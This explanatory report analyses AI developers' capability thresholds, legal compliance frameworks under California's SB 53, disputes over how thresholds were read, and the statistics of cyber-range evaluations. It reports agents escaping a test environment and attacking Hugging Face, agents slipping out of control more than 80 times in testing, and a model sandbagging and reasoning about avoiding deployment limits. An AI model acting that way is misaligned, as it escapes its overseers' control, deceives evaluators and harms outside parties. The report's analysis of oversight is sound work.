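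Anthropic never finished a cyber threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 2.2 (2025) listed cyber operations as an ability that needed more investigation, with no safeguards attached. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, dropped the category. Version 3.4 still has no cyber threshold, and none of the change notes since the rewrite mentions one. The company deals with cyberattacks in the separate document it wrote for California's law.

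### Automated AI research

Thresholds for AI research concern models that speed up the development of better models. The worry is that, even without an attacker, AI abilities could grow faster than anyone can test or control them, and that every other danger would then arrive sooner. None of the thresholds gives a figure for the resulting harm.

| Threshold | What the model does | Compared with |
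|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time, for several months | The pace of progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or probably helps to double the pace of AI progress | The expected pace, and the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI |
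| Google, acceleration | Has made AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates |
| Google, automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | The team's work, at about the same total cost |

Suppose that Northmere's researchers cost $400 million a year and that copies of N-3 could do all their work for $1.5 billion. That is less than five times as much, so N-3 would cross Anthropic's threshold if Northmere had adopted it. N-3 would not cross Google's automation level, because $1.5 billion isn't "approximately comparable" to $400 million. Anthropic's threshold is stricter in this case, and because it specifies a number, it is clear that N-3 would cross it.

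Doubling the pace of progress is a higher bar than it may sound. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much compute each year and become three times as efficient with it. Together these have the same effect as 3 × 3 = 9 times the compute. At double the pace, two years of progress would fit into one:

9 × 9 = 81 times the compute

A company whose researchers became twice as productive wouldn't necessarily reach that figure, because doubling research effort doesn't always double progress. OpenAI's Critical level is higher, at about five times the 2024 pace, although the two companies measure from different starting points.

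Anthropic's earlier wording left open whether AI would cross the threshold by keeping progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half that. In July 2026 Anthropic said this doesn't count, because the overall trend isn't speeding up, even though AI has doubled progress compared with what would have happened without it. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

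An outsider can't calculate from the numbers whether the threshold has been met, because Anthropic doesn't name the index it uses to measure progress and may base its decision on a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed. In an amendment to its share prospectus on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic assessed that this model had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

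Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But even full access to Mythos 5.2 would not let an evaluator check a forecast about models that Anthropic hasn't released. Google's acceleration level is easier to check in this respect because it applies only after AI progress has sped up, but this also means the warning comes later.

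### Who chooses the tests and who decides

None of these thresholds comes with a named test and a score that would count as crossing it. OpenAI describes two kinds of evidence: automated tests that it can run often, and slower studies such as laboratory trials or reviews by outside experts. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical levels to give itself time to prepare. It doesn't publish the alert thresholds in the framework, and it may move one if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

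For AI research, Google may also rely on what it knows about its own progress. Google reasons that a determined attacker might get more out of a model than its weapons tests do, but that no outside group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. The argument is sensible, but it means that some of the main evidence consists of internal records.

Anthropic's 2023 policy was more specific than its current one. It relied on tests chosen in advance and included details such as using 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities and leaving a sixfold safety margin before a dangerous level. Anthropic removed these in October 2024, explaining that fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Since then it has had to argue from all the available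 evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

These are fair reasons for changing tests. But when a company picks the test after training the model, an outsider can't tell whether the company would have accepted a worse result from a different test.

In all three companies, the final decision is internal:

- **OpenAI:** A group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. A board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the same two bodies as reviewing and overseeing decisions, and adds that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to release.
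- **Anthropic:** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also settles questions about what the policy means.
- **Google:** The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework doesn't name this body.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed any threshold. If its models have crossed the AI research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, at least one external reviewer must see the fuller version and publish comments. The reviewer can disagree with Anthropic but can't overrule it.

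### The documents written for legal compliance

The framework that California requires does not have to be the developer's best-known safety policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet the legal requirements.

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sets out tiers of ability for assessing models. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic says in a footnote to the current version of that policy that it deals with the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks".

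On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements. The new document restates the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework for regulators.

SB 53 binds a developer to the framework it publishes under the law. For Anthropic and OpenAI, these are the compliance documents. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, California couldn't penalise it for breaking its legal framework. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply, wherever the statement appeared. New York and Illinois impose similar duties, so the same distinction should apply there.

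SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying changes applies only to the legal framework. But Anthropic has promised to publish each new version of its voluntary policy by the day it takes effect and to record what changed.

A company can have good reason to keep two documents. It may hesitate to publish ambitious goals if a regulator can fine it for missing them, and a voluntary policy lets it aim higher. The danger is that the binding document becomes the weaker one. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, considers Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin also says the framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of its models. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use but,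 as with capability thresholds, leaves the content of that description to the developer.

A reviewer therefore first has to establish which document contains a promise. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level referred to the Preparedness Framework, but whether OpenAI then had a legal duty to add a particular safeguard depends on what it promised in its Frontier Governance Framework.

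### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, reduces them, and organises responsibility for this work.

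The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Much of the shortfall came from companies not adopting practices that others already used. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost all the companies failed to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or to specify the capability level at which they would pause development. They also lacked a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

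The study graded what companies had written, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company removes 35% of the risk. A developer with careful staff would still score badly if its framework were vague, and a detailed framework could score well even if the developer ignored it. The total also depends on the choice of criteria. Someone who cared mainly about whether outsiders can verify a threshold would give more weight to a few of the 65 criteria.

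The grades for Anthropic and Google apply to versions of their policies that have since been replaced. Anthropic has rewritten its policy, adding regular risk reports and some external review but withdrawing its general commitment to pause. Google has added its lower capability levels, more detail on how it decides that a risk is acceptable and a short description of its internal governance. These changes are directly relevant to the study's criteria, and Anthropic's could raise or lower its score. OpenAI's grade still applies to its Preparedness Framework, which has not changed since April 2025, but does not cover the Frontier Governance Framework that it published five months after the study.

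## How have vague thresholds been narrowed or exploited?

Because developers interpret the capability thresholds they write, an unclear one can lose force in four ways.

| Mechanism | How it works | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow interpretation | A developer reads an unclear duty as covering fewer cases | OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Avoidance of a finding | A developer adds safeguards without deciding whether the model crossed the threshold | OpenAI's precautionary ratings |
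| Revision after the fact | A developer rewrites a threshold that existing models already seem to meet | Anthropic and Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Discretion over coverage | An organisation decides for itself whether a rule applies to it | New York City employers that use hiring software |

Vague thresholds can be narrowed or exploited without bad faith. Some are unclear, so developers have to interpret them. Legislators can narrow a bill before it becomes law, as California's did with SB 53, and a company can design a product to fit a published numerical threshold, as Nvidia did with its chips.

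### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires tighter security, protection against misuse after release and help for defenders. For large-scale internal deployment, it also requires safeguards against misalignment that meet the framework's High standard. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff, hiding its abilities or sabotaging research.

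Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53, which took effect in January and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

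OpenAI had already addressed the point in a note near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a High cyber model needs these safeguards. It explained that it had meant they are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

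Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because its less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. The group also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

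### Testing the two readings

The wording favours the Midas Project's interpretation. The requirement applies when a model is High in cybersecurity and the company deploys it internally on a large scale, and neither condition mentions autonomy. The framework discusses long-range autonomy elsewhere as a "research category", a possible danger that OpenAI studies but has not set a threshold for. The drafters could therefore have used the term in this requirement, but they didn't.

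OpenAI has a better argument based on the requirement's purpose. Misalignment safeguards exist to stop a model from copying itself out of the company or sabotaging the company's work. A model that can write an excellent exploit but loses track of its task after an hour probably can't do either. OpenAI reasons that hacking ability removes one obstacle to doing so, but that the model would still need autonomy.

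That argument is harder to apply to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it could not rule out either of the two abilities that can put a model at the High level. Finding and exploiting useful flaws might not involve much autonomy, but it is hard to see how a model could automate whole cyber operations without a good deal of it.

The test results on autonomy are mixed. In simulated networks, OpenAI found that the model kept making coherent progress through long operations, which it took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular. In Irregular's other challenges, it often gave up or asked for hints, and the testers had to tell it to continue. Apollo Research,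 which tests models for deception, found strong sabotage skills, but only on short tasks in which Apollo had told the model to commit sabotage.

OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. But it treated the model as below the required level for autonomy because it did not yet have evidence that the model had reached it, while acknowledging that it had no robust test for autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy, the safeguards might have been required even on its own reading.

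The choice of reading mattered because OpenAI did not claim to meet the stricter one. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but it reviewed a model's actions only after they had happened. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. The better monitoring system it introduced after the July incidents adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin. That cost gives a company a reason to prefer the narrower duty, though nothing public shows that it influenced OpenAI's reading.

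On balance, the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI's is a sensible account of what the text should have said, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept it as an interpretation of the actual wording. Gallagher, who writes from the Midas Project's side of the dispute, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, also found the wording unambiguous. She points out that no independent body exists to settle such a disagreement before a model ships. OpenAI itself drew attention to the problem, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to hide it. It also promised to make its meaning explicit in future versions of the framework, but the text has not changed since April 2025.

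### The July incidents

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch.

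OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. Agents that attack a company for days without direction also seem to have long-range autonomy by any definition. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, drew this conclusion and asked where the safeguards were now. The February argument about "in conjunction with" no longer helps OpenAI for these models.

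The attack doesn't settle the February dispute. It involved newer models, and GPT-5.3-Codex, five months earlier, may have been much less autonomous than they were. Neither side had to answer in February whether a test counts as "internal deployment". In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI lists research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with containment in sandboxes as the safeguard for research. Under that division, the misalignment requirement might not have covered the test in which the agents escaped.

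The attack led to a second dispute, over the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Johnston thought a plain reading put the July models at Critical, and Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased one had met the criteria. But Johnston also saw how OpenAI could disagree. One route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it isn't clear whether the flaws in the July attack qualify. The phrase might require the most serious kind, such as a flaw that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. The other route requires a "novel" strategy against a well-defended target, and it's debatable whether the strategy was novel and the target well defended. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models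 had reached Critical, and promised a technical report instead.

The legal position had also changed. Nolan's February article describes OpenAI's safety commitments as binding under California law, while her July article calls the Preparedness Framework voluntary. Between the two articles, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework. A claim under SB 53 about the July models would therefore have to start from that document, even though the public argument was about the Preparedness Framework.

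### What the California Attorney General has done

In February, a representative of Attorney General Rob Bonta told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. In response to the July attack, Bonta publicly announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed suit on November 16.

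The suit doesn't test the February claim. Its introduction concerns the Hugging Face attack and later incidents, not the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and its first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits those practices produced.

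The state has practical reasons to use older laws. Most of the critical safety incidents defined in SB 53 require actual harm, and the introduction to the complaint alleges no deaths or injuries. To show that a business practice was unfair or misleading, the state doesn't have to prove that a model crossed any threshold. It could still bring SB 53 into the case, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break another statute.

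Part of the complaint does come close to the February question. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the case goes ahead, the state may obtain records showing how OpenAI interpreted those policies at the time. The department says OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and would keep working with the Attorney General.

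Other states have also turned to general law. In August the attorneys general of 15 states, not including California, wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. In the letter, which the Iowa Department of Justice (2026) published, they told the company to preserve its records on the attack and on its policies for safe testing. They also asked OpenAI to stop evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show it can run them safely.

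In August, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for incidents such as break-ins, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The company had lobbied against the original bill. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told him that the extra duties might be necessary but might also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. A statutory duty to monitor would apply whether or not a model had "long-range autonomy", so it would avoid the question that divided OpenAI and its critics in February.

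### Treating a model as above a threshold

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, though it never found that the model had. It had done the same for GPT-5 in biology and chemistry in August 2025, despite lacking definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI based the cyber rating on tests it calls "canary thresholds". The company studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm, concluded that each had required three skills, and chose a test for each skill.

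| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional-level hacking puzzles | Same as its successor | Same as its predecessor |
| Working consistently | CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Carrying out a whole attack | Cyber Range, 15 scenarios in simulated networks | 8 solved | 12 solved |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers passing necessary but not sufficient for the High level, because the tests are easier than real attacks. For example, the simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, which is what CVE-Bench tests. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the gap between 87% and 90% is only about three attempts out of 102. The improvement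 on Cyber Range was much clearer.

There is a good case for acting on results like these, because waiting for proof could mean waiting until somebody has used the model in an attack. Tests can also miss abilities. The card reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on purpose on biology and chemistry questions, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A developer that required definitive evidence would therefore be relying on the model to perform as well as it can on the tests.

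A company that can add safeguards as a precaution, without declaring that its model has crossed a threshold, also faces less pressure to argue that the model is weak. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because under the old policy a crossed threshold could have forced a very costly slowdown. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

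Outsiders cannot easily check a claim that a capability has not been ruled out. If OpenAI had announced that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate attacks on well-defended networks, an evaluator could have tested that claim. OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out, which is a statement about the limits of its evidence. Neither passing nor failing new tests would refute that statement, since a model that fails them all might still pass the next one. An evaluator can check whether the model passed the canary tests if OpenAI shares them (Cyber Range is OpenAI's own), but that wouldn't show whether the model crossed the framework's threshold.

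The biology rating has the same problem. GPT-5.3-Codex scored below the median PhD scientist's 42% on questions about repairing faulty laboratory procedures, but beat the median expert's 22.1% on a harder set of virology questions. These results could support placing the model on either side of the threshold, and OpenAI doesn't choose one. It carried the High rating over from earlier models in the GPT-5 series. It may later be impossible to tell which of these models first gave a novice meaningful help.

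A precautionary rating can also trigger some safeguards and not others. OpenAI wrote at the start of the card that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for High cyber capability. It restricted access, monitored conversations and tightened enforcement against misuse, but did not apply the misalignment requirement. Readers would have expected every associated safeguard, and noticed a missing one, if the model had definitely crossed the threshold, but they can't easily tell which safeguards should apply when the company is only treating it as if it had.

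A developer can give a model a precautionary rating and later find that the model meets the threshold. With Astra, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out the Critical cyber level to concluding that the model met it. OpenAI didn't have to wait for that conclusion to apply safeguards, and outsiders can now test the claim that Astra is at that level. They can also test OpenAI's statement that it could rule out the High level for GPT-5.3-Codex in AI research. An evaluator could refute that statement by showing the model doing a mid-career research engineer's job.

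### Rewriting a threshold that models already meet

Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns help with new biological or chemical weapons. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (2026), the company acknowledged that many models already met it on a "very literal reading" and said it planned to revise the wording. In May 2026 it revised the threshold, which now concerns a well-funded team of recent PhDs and uses 2023 AI models as its baseline.

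A threshold that nearly every capable model meets is useless for deciding which models need more protection. Suppose Northmere had promised its strongest safeguards for any model that "helps experts with work relevant to a weapon". A model that summarises papers well would qualify, since experts read papers. Northmere could follow the wording and restrict a harmless product, ignore it without telling anyone, or admit the mistake and rewrite the threshold. Anthropic chose the last option and explained the problem publicly before it changed the text. Its earlier policy partly supports its account of what it had meant, since the March 2025 threshold, about help to state weapons programmes, already required far more than saving a biologist some time. The fixed 2023 baseline also gives outsiders something definite to compare a model with.

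One objection to the revision is that Anthropic changed the threshold after its models had arguably crossed it. An outsider who read the published text literally would have concluded that the stronger safeguards were due. The company then decided what the threshold had originally meant, without needing anyone outside to agree. A developer that wanted to avoid an expensive safeguard would do the same thing and give the same explanation, so outsiders can't tell from the explanation whether a company is clarifying a threshold or avoiding a safeguard.

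The same edit may bring the wording closer to the danger Anthropic had in mind and also move the threshold further from its current models. Anthropic could help outsiders judge this by applying both the old and new wording to Opus 4.7's test results and publishing the two conclusions, with the safeguards each would have required. If the conclusions differed, readers could see exactly what the revision removed. Documents from before the model was trained, showing how staff had applied the threshold to earlier models, would be stronger evidence of intent than anything written later. Without the comparison or such documents, the public record supports a finding of bad drafting but not of bad faith.

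### New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, organisations decide for themselves whether they are covered. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers software whose score, classification or recommendation serves to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

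The city's final rule defines substantial assistance much more narrowly than ordinary English does, where a program that ranks 500 applicants for a recruiter would qualify. Software counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. Suppose an employer gives the interview 40 points, the software's score 35 and a work sample 25. The software falls outside the law, even if its score decides most close cases. If the score were worth 40 points and the interview 35, the software would be covered. Applicants don't see the weights, and an employer that never wrote any down can say that its recruiters consider everything together.

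In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 published audits, from under 5% of the employers. Some of the other 373 may not have used such software, some may have decided that theirs fell outside the rule, and some may have ignored the rule. The law doesn't require an employer to announce that it isn't covered, so outsiders can't tell which of them, if any, broke the law. The paper calls this "null compliance".

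A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the regulator, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, also had trouble telling them apart. The department had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints, but applicants can't complain about being scored by software if they don't know it happened.

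The city itself narrowed "substantially assist" in a published rule. An employer that finds its software falls outside the rule and publishes nothing has followed the law. The weakness is that the test is narrow, it depends on facts only the employer knows, and the employer doesn't have to record its decision.

### Coverage decisions by AI developers

AI developers make similar decisions under their own frameworks. Google promises new evaluations when an update to a model brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations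 applied. It later said it had run further safety evaluations before the launch.

A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that model. If so, users had a new frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of an older one. The inference is plausible but unconfirmed. Even without it, a score that more than doubles looks like a "material increase in performance", unless Google measures performance by something other than reasoning benchmarks, which the framework allows.

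A numerical threshold still leaves companies this kind of discretion. In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually clear limit: it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher counts this as ignoring the rule, and objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous as a coding agent than as a chatbot. Outsiders can't tell from the published documents whether xAI had always meant to exempt coding models, but they could at least see that the score was above the limit, and so knew which decision to question.

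Such readings risk spreading across the industry. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that when companies' thresholds are hard to compare or audit, one company's weaker trigger puts pressure on the others to match it. A competitor can do so without rewriting its framework, by deciding that its existing wording is ambiguous.

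## Can an outside evaluator measure whether a model has crossed a threshold?

An outside evaluator can measure how well a model does on a test, but deciding whether the score means the model has crossed a threshold requires judgements about the threat, the test and how hard the evaluator tried to bring out the model's ability. Cyberattack capabilities are the easiest to measure, because a simulated network can record exactly how far a model got. Testing biological capabilities requires people in a laboratory, and the company that trained the model holds much of the evidence on automated AI research.

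### From a threshold's wording to a verdict

OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks includes models that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. To test whether Northmere's N-3 has reached that level, evaluators have to turn that description into something they can count.

| Step | Example | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Criminals use the model to take over a company's network | Which attackers and targets matter, and how good "reasonable" defences are |
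| Indicator | How much of the attack the model completes without help | Whether this measure tracks the danger |
| Test | A simulated company network | How closely it resembles a real one |
| Elicitation | Tools, instructions, computing budget and repeated attempts | How much effort a real attacker would make |
| Result | The model takes over the network in 3 of 10 runs | How to treat chance, cheating and faulty runs |
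| Decision | The model has or hasn't crossed the threshold | What result is enough |

Elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full ability, can change a verdict as much as the choice of test can. Suppose one evaluator simulates a company with up-to-date software but no security staff, lets N-3 work for days, and sees it take over the network in half the runs. A second evaluator adds a team to watch for intruders and stops each run after an hour, and N-3 never succeeds. Both evaluators could argue that their network was "reasonably well-defended", but they would reach opposite conclusions about N-3.

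A threshold that refers to expected harm, as Google's does, also requires estimates of how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do. Anterola and colleagues work through these estimates for cyberattacks.

An attacker has to get through every phase, so the chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of getting through each one. If there are five phases and the attacker has an 80% chance of getting through each, the attack succeeds 0.8^5 = 33% of the time. At 90% per phase, it succeeds 59% of the time. An evaluator who put the chance at 90% per phase when it was really 80% would almost double the final estimate.

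The damage figures are also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. The success rates, attack volumes and adjustments for how a developer releases a model are their own illustrative assumptions. They found too little evidence to propose any figure for biology.

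### "The Last Ones"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it, break into one machine after another and take over the whole network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

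Later reports give different numbers for what look like the same models. The intervals in this table are calculated from the counts using the standard exact method.

| Model | Runs finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
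| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The results for Mythos Preview differ because AISI tested two checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, attributes the 6 completions to a newer checkpoint that AISI received after its first report. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) confirms that there were two. An evaluator's verdict on Mythos Preview is therefore incomplete unless it identifies the checkpoint.

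The change for GPT-5.5 is harder to explain. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives the 2 completions from AISI's first report on the model. About two weeks later, AISI reported 3 without commenting on the difference. The Decoder, a technology news site, labels the model in AISI's later chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", so AISI may have tested a variant meant for security work. But AISI's own text calls it GPT-5.5, and no public source confirms that it was a variant. The difference hardly matters for measuring the model's ability, because one extra success in ten runs could easily be due to chance.

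### What ten runs can show

A 95% interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. The exact method excludes a rate if a result at least as extreme would occur less than 2.5% of the time at that rate. A model with a true success rate of 31% would fail all ten runs about 2.4% of the time (0.69^10 ≈ 0.024). So 0 successes in 10 runs rules out rates above about 31%, but a model with a true success rate of 20% would produce the same result about 11% of the time.

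The two Mythos Preview results also overlap. If the checkpoints were equally capable, nine completions in 20 runs would split 6 to 3 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. Other evidence supports AISI's view that the newer checkpoint was stronger. It finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the earlier checkpoint had never finished, in 3 of 10 runs.

Counting completed steps gives more information from the same runs. The table counts a model that stops at step 31 as a failure, just like one that stops at step 3, although the two may pose very different risks. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, which shows a difference that the overlapping intervals leave uncertain. But the average weights every step equally, even though one difficult step may be all that prevents a model from taking control of the network.

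It takes many runs to show that a model rarely succeeds. An evaluator would need 72 failures in a row to bring the upper end of the interval down to 5%. Even then, the interval would apply only to this network, because repeating one simulation doesn't show how the model would do against a different network. AISI had only two such simulations in May.

A low success rate may be enough for an attacker. A model that succeeds in 30% of runs has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. In a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders, but the attacker could then try another company.

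Evaluators often compare results without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used either.

### From 10 million tokens to 100 million

AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens for each run of The Last Ones, counting what the model read, what it wrote and its reasoning. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model it tested could finish the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, Mythos Preview would have scored 0 of 10, the same as much weaker models. An accurate report that no model finished the attack could then have led readers to conclude, wrongly, that none was able to.

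The number of completed steps also rose with the budget. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, found that three of the five models in their data were still improving at 100 million tokens. The scores of those three are therefore lower bounds. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was already completing most of the steps. (The earlier checkpoint had still been improving at 100 million.)

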